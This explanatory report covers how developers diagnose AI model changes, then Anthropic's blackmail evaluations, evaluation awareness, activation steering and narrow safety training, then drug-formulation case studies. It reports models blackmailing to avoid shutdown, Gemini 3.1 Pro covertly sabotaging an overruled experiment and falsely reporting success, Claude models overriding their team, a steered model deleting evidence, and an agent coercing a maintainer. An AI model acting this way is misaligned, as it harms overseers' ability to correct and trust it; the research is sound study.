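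Anthropic could sometimes rule out a possible cause much faster than an outsider could. When a user sent transcripts of five faulty sessions, bcherny checked the usage data that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort setting was not the cause. In the turns where the model had invented facts, such as a version number, it had not reasoned at all. bcherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and he suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated. One user replied that this helped enormously, but another said the results were still poor. Anthropic's later account didn't mention adaptive thinking, so readers can't tell whether the company had ruled it out.

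### Comparing snapshots from the inside

Without waiting for complaints, developers can compare the internal workings of two model snapshots to look for changes that ordinary tests might miss. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described two methods in the model's system card.

One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as combinations of features. Only a few of the many features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Anthropic works out what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most strongly and the next words it makes more likely. One feature, for example, responds to fabricated claims and makes words like "fake" and "fraud" more likely.

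Anthropic trained the autoencoder on a snapshot from partway through post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. Anthropic then ran the same texts through an early post-training snapshot and the final model, averaged each feature's activation in each, and ranked the features by how much their averages had changed.

In scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that grew most. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the increase there could not have come from the model writing that it suspected a test. Some of the model's better behaviour, including in blackmail tests, may therefore come from recognising that the situation is artificial.

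Other changes looked more like real improvements. Features associated with harmful AI characters and with descriptions of misaligned AI became less active. On questions designed to test sycophancy, features for factual explanation became more active, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that the model flattered users less. As a control, Anthropic ran the comparison on ordinary pretraining documents and found little change.

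The other method exaggerates differences in the models' output. Logit diff amplification changes the logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next fragment of text:

logits_amplified = logits_target + α × (logits_target − logits_previous)

Here the target is the new model, the previous model is the one it is compared with, and α sets how much to exaggerate the difference between them. An α of 0 gives the new model, and an α of −1 gives the previous one. An α of 1 doubles the difference.

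Suppose the model can either call a scenario a test or carry on with the task. In the previous model, the score for calling it a test is 6 points below the alternative, which gives a probability of about 0.25 per cent. In the new model it is 4 points below, for a probability of 1.8 per cent. With α set to 1, the gap becomes:

−4 + 1 × (−4 − (−6)) = −2

In the amplified model, the probability is about 12 per cent, so a tester would need about eight attempts on average to see the behaviour, compared with about 56 in the new model.

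Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. Amplifying the differences made the model more likely to identify scenarios as tests, and it often did so earlier in its answer. It also made the model blunter, which Anthropic attributes to its efforts to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic warns that taking those efforts too far might make a model rude.

Amplification can reveal the direction of a change, but nobody uses the amplified model, and exaggerating a harmless difference may make it look important. The ranking of features is also hard to interpret. Software wrote most of the labels, and the features that grew most include one for colons after field names in a data format. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among the changes, but cautioned that its experiments were "far from airtight".

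Neither method identifies what in training caused the change. The early and final snapshots differ by all the post-training between them, so comparing them can't show which examples or rewards made a feature grow. Anthropic would need an experiment like the one Xiao and Aranguri ran on OLMo to find that out.

### What internal records could settle

The developers were much surer of their findings when they could easily remove one change at a time. Anthropic could delete a line from a system prompt and measure the effect. For the goblins, OpenAI relied on comparing scores instead of retraining, and for GPT-4o it offered only an early assessment.

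Even these partial answers required records that outsiders did not have, including the scores given to individual training answers, usage data from many users and snapshots of the model from partway through training. Outsiders could notice the problem and supply examples, which helped Anthropic a great deal. They could also propose causes, but benvanik had only his own logs to test his against.

A developer could have the records without yet knowing the answer. OpenAI knew that it had a reward for the Nerdy style, but not that the reward favoured goblins. If it had published a list of its reward signals in November 2025, the list could have been complete and accurate without mentioning creatures. The list might still have helped outsiders connect the Nerdy reward with the concentration of goblins in the Nerdy style.

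A developer also doesn't always need to know the cause. OpenAI solved its immediate problem by restoring the old GPT-4o, without finding out which changes were responsible. It promised to keep investigating, but doing so was now less urgent. Researchers still need to know the cause to judge whether an old finding applies to the next model, because the developer might reuse one of the changes.

### Which investigations companies publish

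These three accounts, from two companies, are not a representative sample. Each followed public complaints, and in each the developer could report having acted on the problem. A company has less reason to publish an investigation that found no cause, or one into a fault its users never noticed. The absence of such investigations probably makes developers look better at finding the causes of faults than they are. On the other hand, a fault that is traced quickly rarely merits a public explanation, so the published cases may be unusually difficult ones. The accounts show that developers can be slow or unsure even with full access to their own records, but not how often this happens.

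Companies also choose which evidence to include. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has consistently denied weakening its models to cope. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money, and that faster responses were an excuse. In its account, Anthropic mentions both speed and lower costs for users. An outsider would need to see the internal discussions behind the change to find out how much Anthropic's own costs had mattered.

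## One finding followed across releases: blackmail by Claude models

One AI safety finding has an unusually long public history. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its own models and its competitors' models would use blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down. Over the next year, it published some results for newer models, withheld others, and described some of the training that had changed the behaviour. Each of these steps changed what a careful outsider could conclude from the original finding.

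### The 2025 study

The study was about what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own with tools takes harmful actions to advance its goals. The researchers built fictional situations by hand to tempt models into doing this. In the best-known one, the model is an assistant at a company. It learns from the company's emails that it is about to be shut down, and it also learns something it could use to blackmail the person responsible.

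*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's later account of the problem, reproduces a model's reasoning in one version of the scenario. The model had been given the goal of serving American interests, and a man called Kyle was about to wipe it. The emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. The model called blackmail an ethical grey area but reasoned that being shut down would permanently end its work towards its goal, and it decided to use the affair as leverage.

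According to Anthropic, every leading model in the study was surprisingly likely to choose blackmail, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic had never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in real use.

An outsider could conclude from this that these models would sometimes choose blackmail, and no later release could disprove that. The rate was less informative, because the researchers had designed the situation to put models under pressure. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell what caused the behaviour, and at first Anthropic didn't know either. But models from several companies behaved alike. A reward signal used only at Anthropic couldn't explain blackmail by GPT-4.1, so the cause was more likely something the companies had in common, such as similar pretraining text or similar gaps in safety training.

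### Two failures in 52,000 prompts

By September 2025, Anthropic had added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. It ran about 52,000 prompts from the expanded set on each model, half of them with extended thinking. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 consistently misbehaved, while the new Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action only twice, both times without extended thinking.

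The old rate clearly no longer described Anthropic's newest model, but the number of prompts makes the result look more general than it was. In a later system card, Anthropic described this kind of test as many similar variants of three core scenarios. Thousands of variants can measure a model's behaviour in those scenarios very precisely, but they give little information about how it behaves in other situations.

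Anthropic also warned that Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to consider that it might be in a test. Fortune (2025) reported that this could affect the model's safety. Two outside organisations found the same in snapshots from shortly before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, found unambiguous references to testing 58 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained why the new model deceived less.

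A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* asks, if 20 per cent of a model's answers mention a test, how far researchers can trust the other 80 per cent. The worry applies to older models too. When AISI asked the models directly whether a scenario was a test or real use, Sonnet 4.5 answered about as accurately as its predecessors. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier models might have recognised the fiction and played along. If so, the alarming blackmail rates of 2025 were also a poor guide to real situations.

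### A line on page 88

The rates may also have been near zero because Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test. The system card's passage on the blackmail results doesn't mention such training, but there are hints of it elsewhere in the card, which is nearly 150 pages long.

Ten pages before the blackmail results, Anthropic discusses why the model recognised tests so often. It had no complete explanation, but it expected a connection with its expanded safety training, which now covered behaviours similar to some of those in its tests. Five pages later, it quotes remarks the model made during training. In one, the model suspected it was being tested on whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve its own existence.

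The clearest hint is on page 88, in a list of datasets for experiments on the model's internal workings. One dataset, Synthetic Honeypots, contains computer-generated scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Anthropic describes them as "from a distribution very similar to ones we used in training".

A reader could easily miss this line or read too much into it. The list has a separate entry for the blackmail scenarios, and that entry lacks the remark about training. An outsider who found the line could conclude that Anthropic had trained the model on some kind of artificial temptations, but could only suspect that they resembled the blackmail test.

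Other figures in the card partly supported this suspicion. Bad behaviour had almost disappeared in Anthropic's handbuilt scenarios but had fallen much less in AISI's more varied ones, where the model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The change was also smaller in Anthropic's automated audits, in which another model improvises situations from about 400 instructions. The main score for misaligned behaviour in those audits improved by more than half.

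Narrow training would produce this pattern, but so would test recognition, if the model more easily recognised the handbuilt scenarios as tests. The measures also count different things. AISI's results were not a fully independent check, because it had based its scenarios partly on Anthropic's.

### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic tried to measure how much test recognition mattered by suppressing it inside the model. The researchers found four directions by subtracting one set of activations from another, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo. For fiction, they used the sentences "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They took another ten directions from features related to fiction, fakery or tests, some of which they had found by comparing snapshots.

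They then ran the scenarios again. At every step, they pushed the model's activations away from one of these directions, so that it would treat the situation as more real. This technique is called activation steering. It produced different results for different scenarios:

| Scenarios | How often Sonnet 4.5 called them a test | Harmful actions, unaltered | Harmful actions, recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4, for comparison |
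|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

As a control, the researchers pushed the model away from ten random features with the same force. The model took no harmful actions, so disturbing it does not by itself explain the effect.

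In one honeypot, the model had the chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance check. Normally it refused, and it didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed one of the test-related directions, the model deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model writes nothing about it. Anthropic also considered another possible explanation, that the intervention had impaired the model's reasoning. It could not fully rule out that some of its directions combined test recognition with ethical behaviour.

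Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained only some of the improvement, because even the altered Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4. For research sabotage, the difference between a few per cent and over 40 per cent is far too large to be chance. The honeypot evidence is weaker because there were only 100 prompts, so the gap between the altered Sonnet 4.5's worst result, 8 or 9 per cent, and Sonnet 4's 11 per cent could easily be chance. But most directions had a smaller effect, and the worst of 14 results will look bad partly through luck.

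The published results don't cover the blackmail scenarios themselves, so they bear on the original finding only indirectly.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* rightly cautioned that the experiment did not reveal a secretly malicious model. The altered model mostly failed by complying with harmful instructions rather than by pursuing its own goals. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi doubted that test recognition was the main reason for the better results, because the model had improved even in situations it could not have distinguished from ordinary use.

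By the end of September 2025, an outsider had good reason to think that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than Sonnet 4, but that its near-zero rate exaggerated the improvement. The card did not contain enough information to work out by how much.

### Withheld results for Haiku 4.5

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October. This time Anthropic chose not to publish full results for the blackmail suite. Haiku 4.5 had often identified all three kinds of scenario as tests. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised tests without mentioning it, and did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real emergencies.

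This was a good reason to withhold the results, since a row of zeros would have reassured people too much. But it also applied to Sonnet 4.5, whose near-zero rates Anthropic had published weeks before. Anthropic even compared the two models' awareness when explaining its decision. An outsider who read the new card should therefore have trusted the old figures less, even though nobody had retested Sonnet 4.5.

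Full results might not have been comparable anyway. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists three kinds of scenario, which are blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The Sonnet 4.5 card lists research sabotage instead of attempted murder. The Haiku 4.5 card also describes the model as substantially more aligned than its predecessor, but readers had to judge that claim mainly from other tests.

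### What Anthropic had trained on

By May 2026 at the latest, Anthropic had explicitly described the connection between the training and the test. Kutasov and colleagues explain that researchers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the test. In each, a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on such scenarios.

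Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the original blackmail. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety examples were ordinary chats without tools, which did not prepare the models to work as agents. They suggest that in the blackmail scenario, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like the AIs it had learned about from fiction, many of which behave badly.

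They have two good pieces of evidence for this. In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training had become tied mainly to the name Claude. They also trained a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs and kept the later training the same, and the resulting model misbehaved less.

Their case against the alternatives is less complete. One alternative was that Anthropic's safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, and another was that training for abilities such as coding had. They reject both partly because further reinforcement learning made their experimental models behave better. But this training used only tasks aimed at preventing harm, so it gives little reason to rule out ability training as a cause.

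Next, they gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took harmful actions, averaged over blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, keeping only answers that resist the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
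| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The 15 per cent is surprisingly high, because each of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed a model resisting a temptation very like those in the test. The model apparently learned little from examples that showed only the right action.

To get better examples, the researchers generated answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open and to respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. These answers more often discussed why the harmful action would be wrong, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

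The advice examples were quite unlike the test. In them, a user faced the dilemma and asked for help, and the model had no tools and took no action. Even so, training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios similar to the test, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers again mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent.

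In another experiment, they trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures cover only blackmail and come from a different experimental model, so they can't be compared with the 22 per cent in the table. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many portrayed ordinary difficult conversations with users. The researchers wrote them to demonstrate good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they aren't sure what made the stories work, and any stories about kind AIs might have been enough.

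### Why Sonnet 4.5 failed elsewhere

Training on scenarios like the test reduced bad behaviour on the test but not in held-out automated audits. Training on the advice examples improved behaviour in both. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like scenarios makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

They see the same pattern in Sonnet 4.5. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. On their account, Sonnet 4.5 had learned how to behave in a particular kind of scenario. Anthropic trained the later models on the constitution, careful ethical reasoning and a wider range of situations, which gave them more to draw on in unfamiliar situations.

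This is an inference from smaller experiments. Anthropic did not report retraining Sonnet 4.5 without the scenarios. The later models also differ from it in many other ways, including what Kutasov and colleagues call more prosaic improvements to data and rewards. But the evidence is better than anything OpenAI published about flattery in GPT-4o, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect.

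The account also changes how an outsider should interpret the almost identical scores of Opus 4.5, which took no harmful actions in these evaluations, and Sonnet 4.5, which took almost none. Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.5 on such scenarios, so its score is evidence of a general improvement. Sonnet 4.5's score is mostly evidence that its training worked on the kind of scenarios it covered. The two cases correspond, respectively, to broad and narrow training in the earlier example with invented numbers, where the chance of a fresh failure differed greatly between them.

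The models' training data also ended at different times. According to the system cards, Sonnet 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, while Opus 4.5's public web data ran only to May 2025. Anthropic published the blackmail study in June 2025, so Sonnet 4.5's pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that, even for Opus 4.5, a perfect score does not show that the model is safe in every situation. Dropping the test-like scenarios from training also did not end the problem of test recognition. Anthropic still mentions "concerning hints" of it in its system card for the later Claude Opus 4.8.

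### New failures in new scenarios

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six companies for new kinds of failure instead of repeating the blackmail test. In their simulations, models secretly altered code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

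In one scenario, the model under test runs experiments at a fictional AI laboratory for a team that wants to remove another model's capacity for a kind of introspection. The model under test has objected, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the experiment would alert the team. Instead, it replaced the data needed for the procedure with zeros, so that the training finished without removing anything. It reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project leader asked direct questions.

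The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. The Claude models never hid their interference, but several of them often overrode the team openly:

| Claude model | Runs with open, unauthorised interference |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 |
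| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 |

Twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but Lynch and colleagues warn against using them to rank models. If a model shows no covert sabotage in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 16 per cent, based on the same kind of 95 per cent interval the researchers use. The intervals for open interference are about 3 to 30 per cent for Opus 4.7 and about 11 to 47 per cent for Opus 4.8, so the apparent rise between those two releases could be chance.

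Search bias is a second problem, and more runs would not solve it. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they developed this scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might do better simply because nobody had adjusted the details to provoke it. This may explain some of the difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

In the earlier findings, Claude models rarely misbehaved when they mentioned being tested. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sabotaged the experiment most often, also suspected a test most often. It committed covert sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test, and in four of the other eight. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, and they can't correct its results by a fixed amount.

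### What expired and what survived

The blackmail rates from 2025 still describe Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the original scenarios, but they stopped being valid estimates for newer Claude models when Sonnet 4.5 was released. Sonnet 4.5's own rate later became much weaker evidence of safety, even though the model had not changed, because readers learned more about how Anthropic had produced it.

The original study raised the broader concern that a model with a goal, access to tools and little supervision might act against the people it works for. Newer models still do so in some simulations, though the Claude models in the laboratory scenario at least told the team. Lynch and colleagues also describe a real case from outside the laboratory, which involved coercion but not blackmail. After a volunteer who maintained a piece of software rejected code from an AI agent, the agent published a personal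 attack on him to make him change his mind.

These new failures don't show that Anthropic's fix for blackmail failed, because Lynch and colleagues used different scenarios. The failures also can't show whether Claude models have become better or worse overall since 2025. Lynch and colleagues don't list Opus 4, Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5 among their models, and researchers who search hard enough for failures will usually find some.

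The explanation for the blackmail may hold up longer than any of the rates. If models misbehave where their safety training has gaps, researchers should expect new failures whenever developers give models unfamiliar kinds of work. The summer 2026 results are consistent with this, but they are not a strong test of it, because the researchers chose scenarios in which they hoped to find failures.

### Would a plainer statement have helped?

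When Anthropic published the blackmail results in September 2025, it could have added a sentence saying whether it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. It gave that kind of detail about a test of ability in November, when it corrected the Opus 4.5 card to explain that it had trained the model on the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, as well as on the training questions. The correction added that the reported scores came from separate questions on which Anthropic had not trained the model, so readers can tell how the training relates to the scores.

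A similar sentence about blackmail would have shown researchers that they needed to test Sonnet 4.5 in different kinds of situations to find out whether it had improved generally. From the warnings about test recognition, they would have concluded that the scenarios needed to be more realistic, but a more realistic blackmail scenario would still have resembled the training. The sentence would also have given readers a second reason to disregard the withheld Haiku 4.5 results, and made them more cautious about comparing Sonnet 4.5's near-zero rates with those of other companies' models.

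It might not have changed many people's overall judgement of the model. Anyone who took the warnings about test recognition seriously already had reason to distrust the near-zero rates, and the card contained other evidence of improvement. Anthropic may also not have known in September how poorly the narrow training would generalise.

Anthropic is also the only source for the causal account. Its researchers ran the experiments on its own models with its own data, and only Anthropic can confirm that it trained just two released models on the scenarios. The account calls for some caution because it reflects well on Anthropic's newer models. But it includes an unflattering admission about two models that Anthropic had presented as major improvements, which a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out.

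Outsiders could test parts of the account. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source program from Anthropic in which one model plays out a simulated situation with another. As long as Anthropic still serves both models, anyone with access could use Petri to compare Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 in scenarios unlike the blackmail test. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, Sonnet 4.5 should do noticeably worse. Researchers could also train one copy of an open model such as OLMo on scenarios like the blackmail test and another on ethical advice, then compare the two on held-out tests. But to check which scenarios Anthropic used to train Claude, someone would have to see the training records.

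## Comparison with drug labels and clinical registries

A drug manufacturer must tell a regulator how it makes the drug and report later changes, and the regulator can demand tests or stop sales. Doctors and patients see much less of this information. Their position is similar to that of an AI researcher with a release note, except that an independent regulator has read the full account.

### What a drug label leaves out

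In the United States, a drug's label is a long document written for doctors. In 2006, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* added a summary called Highlights to the labels of new and recently approved drugs. Highlights includes the heading "Recent Major Changes", according to the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations. Under it, the manufacturer lists substantive revisions to five sections: the boxed warning, the approved uses, the dosage, the contraindications (reasons not to give the drug) and the other warnings.

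Each entry gives the month and year of the revision. Under the same FDA rule, the manufacturer must remove the entry at the first reprint after a year. A doctor who wants to know how the advice has changed over five years therefore needs the old labels too.

A dated list like this is more useful than many release notes, but it records changes in the advice about a drug, not in the drug itself. A new factory or a different way of purifying the active ingredient produces no entry. Many labels name inactive ingredients, such as fillers and stabilisers, but in a section that the list of major changes doesn't cover.

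### Approval, notice or annual report

Manufacturers report those changes to the FDA instead. Under eCFR's *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (an NDA is a new drug application), a company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before it distributes the altered drug. What it must do next depends on how likely the change is to cause harm:

| Potential for harm | Examples | What the company must do |
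|---|---|---|
| Substantial | New inactive ingredient; new synthesis that may alter the impurities | Get the FDA's approval before distribution |
| Moderate | New container that does not affect the drug's quality | Notify the FDA, usually at least 30 days before distribution |
| Minimal | Replacement equipment of the same design; removal of a colouring | Describe the change in the next annual report |

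For the first two tiers, the company must describe the change in detail and supply its studies and data. If the company files a major change under the middle tier, the FDA has 30 days to tell it to wait for approval. If the FDA later rejects a change that is already on the market, the agency can order the company to stop distributing the changed drug. Even a minor change needs a full description, a date and test data, though the FDA may not see these for a year.

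Because drug companies have a duty to report changes, the FDA can also normally assume that a company that has filed nothing about its stabiliser has either kept it the same or broken the law. Researchers cannot make the same assumption when an AI developer's release notes don't mention a change.

Biological drugs need more care because companies produce them in living cells and their large molecules are hard to describe completely. A parallel rule in the eCFR, with similar tiers, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that a change has no adverse effect. The manufacturer does this with a comparability study of the drug from before and after the change. It starts with laboratory tests of structure, purity, activity and stability. If these leave doubt, it may have to test the drug in animals or people. The two versions may differ, as long as the differences don't make the drug less safe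 or effective.

Unwanted immune reactions are especially hard to predict. The review *Protein comparability assessments and potential applicability of high throughput biophysical methods* attributes them to causes that include the patient's health, clumping of the protein, and substances that leach from the container. One of its examples is the drug Eprex.

### Eprex: an old stopper and a new stabiliser

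Eprex is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts bone marrow to make red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sells it outside the United States, mainly for anaemia in people with kidney disease. Until 1998, Eprex contained albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabiliser. In most countries, the company then replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent, to remove a theoretical risk of infection. The European Union had directed it to make the change, according to Pharmaceutical Technology (2004), a trade magazine.

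Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, a severe anaemia in which the bone marrow almost stops producing red cells. Their immune systems had made antibodies against the drug that also disabled the body's own hormone. Doctors had reported only three such cases in the previous decade. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (Bennett, Luminari and colleagues, 2004) reports 175 cases among Eprex patients between January 1998 and April 2004, compared with 11 and five for two rival products. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005) attributes 206 cases to Eprex, using reports to Johnson & Johnson from 1989 to June 2004. The company funded that study.

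Almost all the patients had injected the drug under the skin. In December 2002, more than four years after the reformulation began, European authorities told doctors not to give it to kidney patients that way.

Johnson & Johnson set up a 100-person crash programme to find the cause, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The investigators found nothing wrong with the manufacturing process. But when they separated the contents of prefilled syringes in an experimental chemical test, they saw traces of unexpected substances from the rubber stoppers, which the company had used since 1994. Unlike the albumin, the new stabiliser apparently drew compounds out of the rubber. In mice, these compounds strengthened the immune response to a test protein.

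By then Johnson & Johnson had begun to coat the stoppers, which prevented the leaching. Boven and colleagues could therefore compare four versions of Eprex injected under the skin:

| Version | Cases | Patient-years of use | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 182 | 530,991 | 3.43 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 43,659 | 0.23 |
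| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 71,630 | 0.14 |
| Albumin, vial or syringe | 10 | 598,690 | 0.17 |

The rate was high only where polysorbate touched uncoated rubber. A coarse list of changes from 1998, like the one proposed earlier for AI developers, would have correctly marked the stabiliser "changed" and the stopper "unchanged". A reader could still have dismissed the stopper as a cause because it had not changed.

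The comparison is uncertain because it depends on how Boven and colleagues classified 27 of the 182 cases in the first row. They assigned all 27, who had used both kinds of polysorbate syringe, to the uncoated kind. If they had assigned them to the coated kind instead, its rate would have been 6.4 per 10,000, more than twice the rate for the uncoated kind.

Their estimates give a good reason to prefer their choice. They estimated that patients who had switched from uncoated syringes accounted for about a quarter of coated-syringe use from 2001 to 2003. At the uncoated rate, the other three-quarters would have produced about 12 cases, but they recorded only one among patients who had used only coated syringes. This comparison may still slightly overstate the coating's benefit, because the disease appeared nine months after first exposure on average, and some strengths of Eprex did not get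 coated stoppers until 2003.

Other researchers preferred a different explanation, that the protein clumped together. *Early Implementation of QbD in Biopharmaceutical Development* calls this one of the most prevalent explanations. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)*, a case report on a similar drug, describes the theory that Eprex without albumin is less stable in heat. Polysorbate alone can't easily explain the low rates in vials and coated syringes, but it is harder to rule out clumping that also depended on the syringe. Heat doesn't distinguish the theories either, because warm syringes also leached more rubber compounds.

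Bennett and colleagues report that the rate of cases fell by 83 per cent after improvements in how hospitals and patients stored, handled and administered Eprex. The coated stoppers arrived during the same period, so the decline doesn't settle the dispute. As with OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o, several things had changed at once. A later mouse study, *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities (IIRMIs)*, still described the precise combination of factors as unresolved.

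Johnson & Johnson concluded that companies should run new clinical trials whenever they use a new process to make an established biological drug. This rule would have suited the company, because it would have put the greatest burden on makers of cheaper copies. It would also have been a poor safeguard against this disease. Even at the peak rate of 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years, a trial would have needed about 6,500 patient-years to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. Reports from doctors after the drug went on sale exposed the problem.

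### Levothyrox: a short list of changes and no cause

The French drug regulator knew every ingredient that had changed in Levothyrox and still could not explain what patients reported. Levothyrox contains levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone whose dose doctors have to adjust carefully for each patient. French authorities had asked for a version that would keep its strength better in storage. In March 2017, the manufacturer, Merck, replaced the filler lactose with mannitol and citric acid without changing the active ingredient. About 2.2 million patients switched to the new version within months.

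The French regulator, ANSM, began monitoring side effects as soon as the new formula went on sale. The inquiry was meant to focus on disturbed hormone levels, but patients submitted so many reports from August 2017 that ANSM had to widen it to all side effects (ANSM, 2018). ANSM's *Point d’actualité sur le Levothyrox et les autres médicaments* (2017) gives a total of 14,633 reports by 15 September. By 17 April 2018, 31,411 patients had reported side effects, about 1.43 per cent of those treated.

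Patients most often complained of fatigue, headaches, insomnia, dizziness, depression, muscle and joint pain, and hair loss, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. These were also known side effects of the old formula, but ANSM called the frequency of the reports "totally unexpected" (in translation). This frequency is hard to compare with that for other drugs because patients could easily report side effects through a government website. ANSM warned that far fewer side effects than usual had gone unreported, according to the same newspaper.

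ANSM's *Les études menées et les analyses en laboratoire* describes the agency's search for a cause. Its laboratories found similar amounts of the hormone in both formulas, and only traces of an unwanted mirror-image form. They also tested for metals and a preservative. Researchers using health insurance data found no rise in deaths, hospital admissions or sick leave of a week or more that they could link to the new formula, but they found about 360,000 extra consultations, an increase of 2 per cent, mostly between August and October.

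The timing of those visits has at least two explanations. Most patients had switched in May, and media coverage may have led them to notice symptoms or blame the tablets for them. Symptoms from a slightly wrong dose can also take time to develop, and patients need repeated appointments to correct the dose, so ANSM had expected more visits.

Hormone levels explain only part of the pattern. Among 1,745 patients with test results from before and after the switch, 67 per cent had normal levels, 23 per cent had too little hormone activity and 10 per cent had too much. Concordet, Gandia and colleagues report these figures in *Levothyrox® New and Old Formulations* (2019) and question the trial that had supported the change. In that trial, 204 healthy volunteers took both formulas, and the researchers measured each person's total exposure to the hormone in the blood. The average ratio of new to old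 exposure fell within the required range of 0.90 to 1.11.

An average can hide large individual differences. If half the patients absorbed 20 per cent more from the new tablets and half absorbed 20 per cent less, the average would not change. Concordet and colleagues recalculated the ratio for each volunteer from data the regulator had published. After they subtracted the hormone already in the blood, only 67 of the 204 volunteers had a ratio within the permitted range.

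Identical tablets could produce the same result, because each volunteer took each formula only once and absorption varies from one dose to the next. If it varied with a standard deviation of about 18 per cent, two doses of the same tablet would give a ratio outside the range about two-thirds of the time. To separate this variation from a real difference between the formulas, researchers would need to give each volunteer each formula more than once. Concordet and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was not designed to assess individual differences and call their result a warning signal. In *Authors' Reply to Coste et al* (2019), Concordet, Gandia and colleagues add that they never claimed to explain the symptoms.

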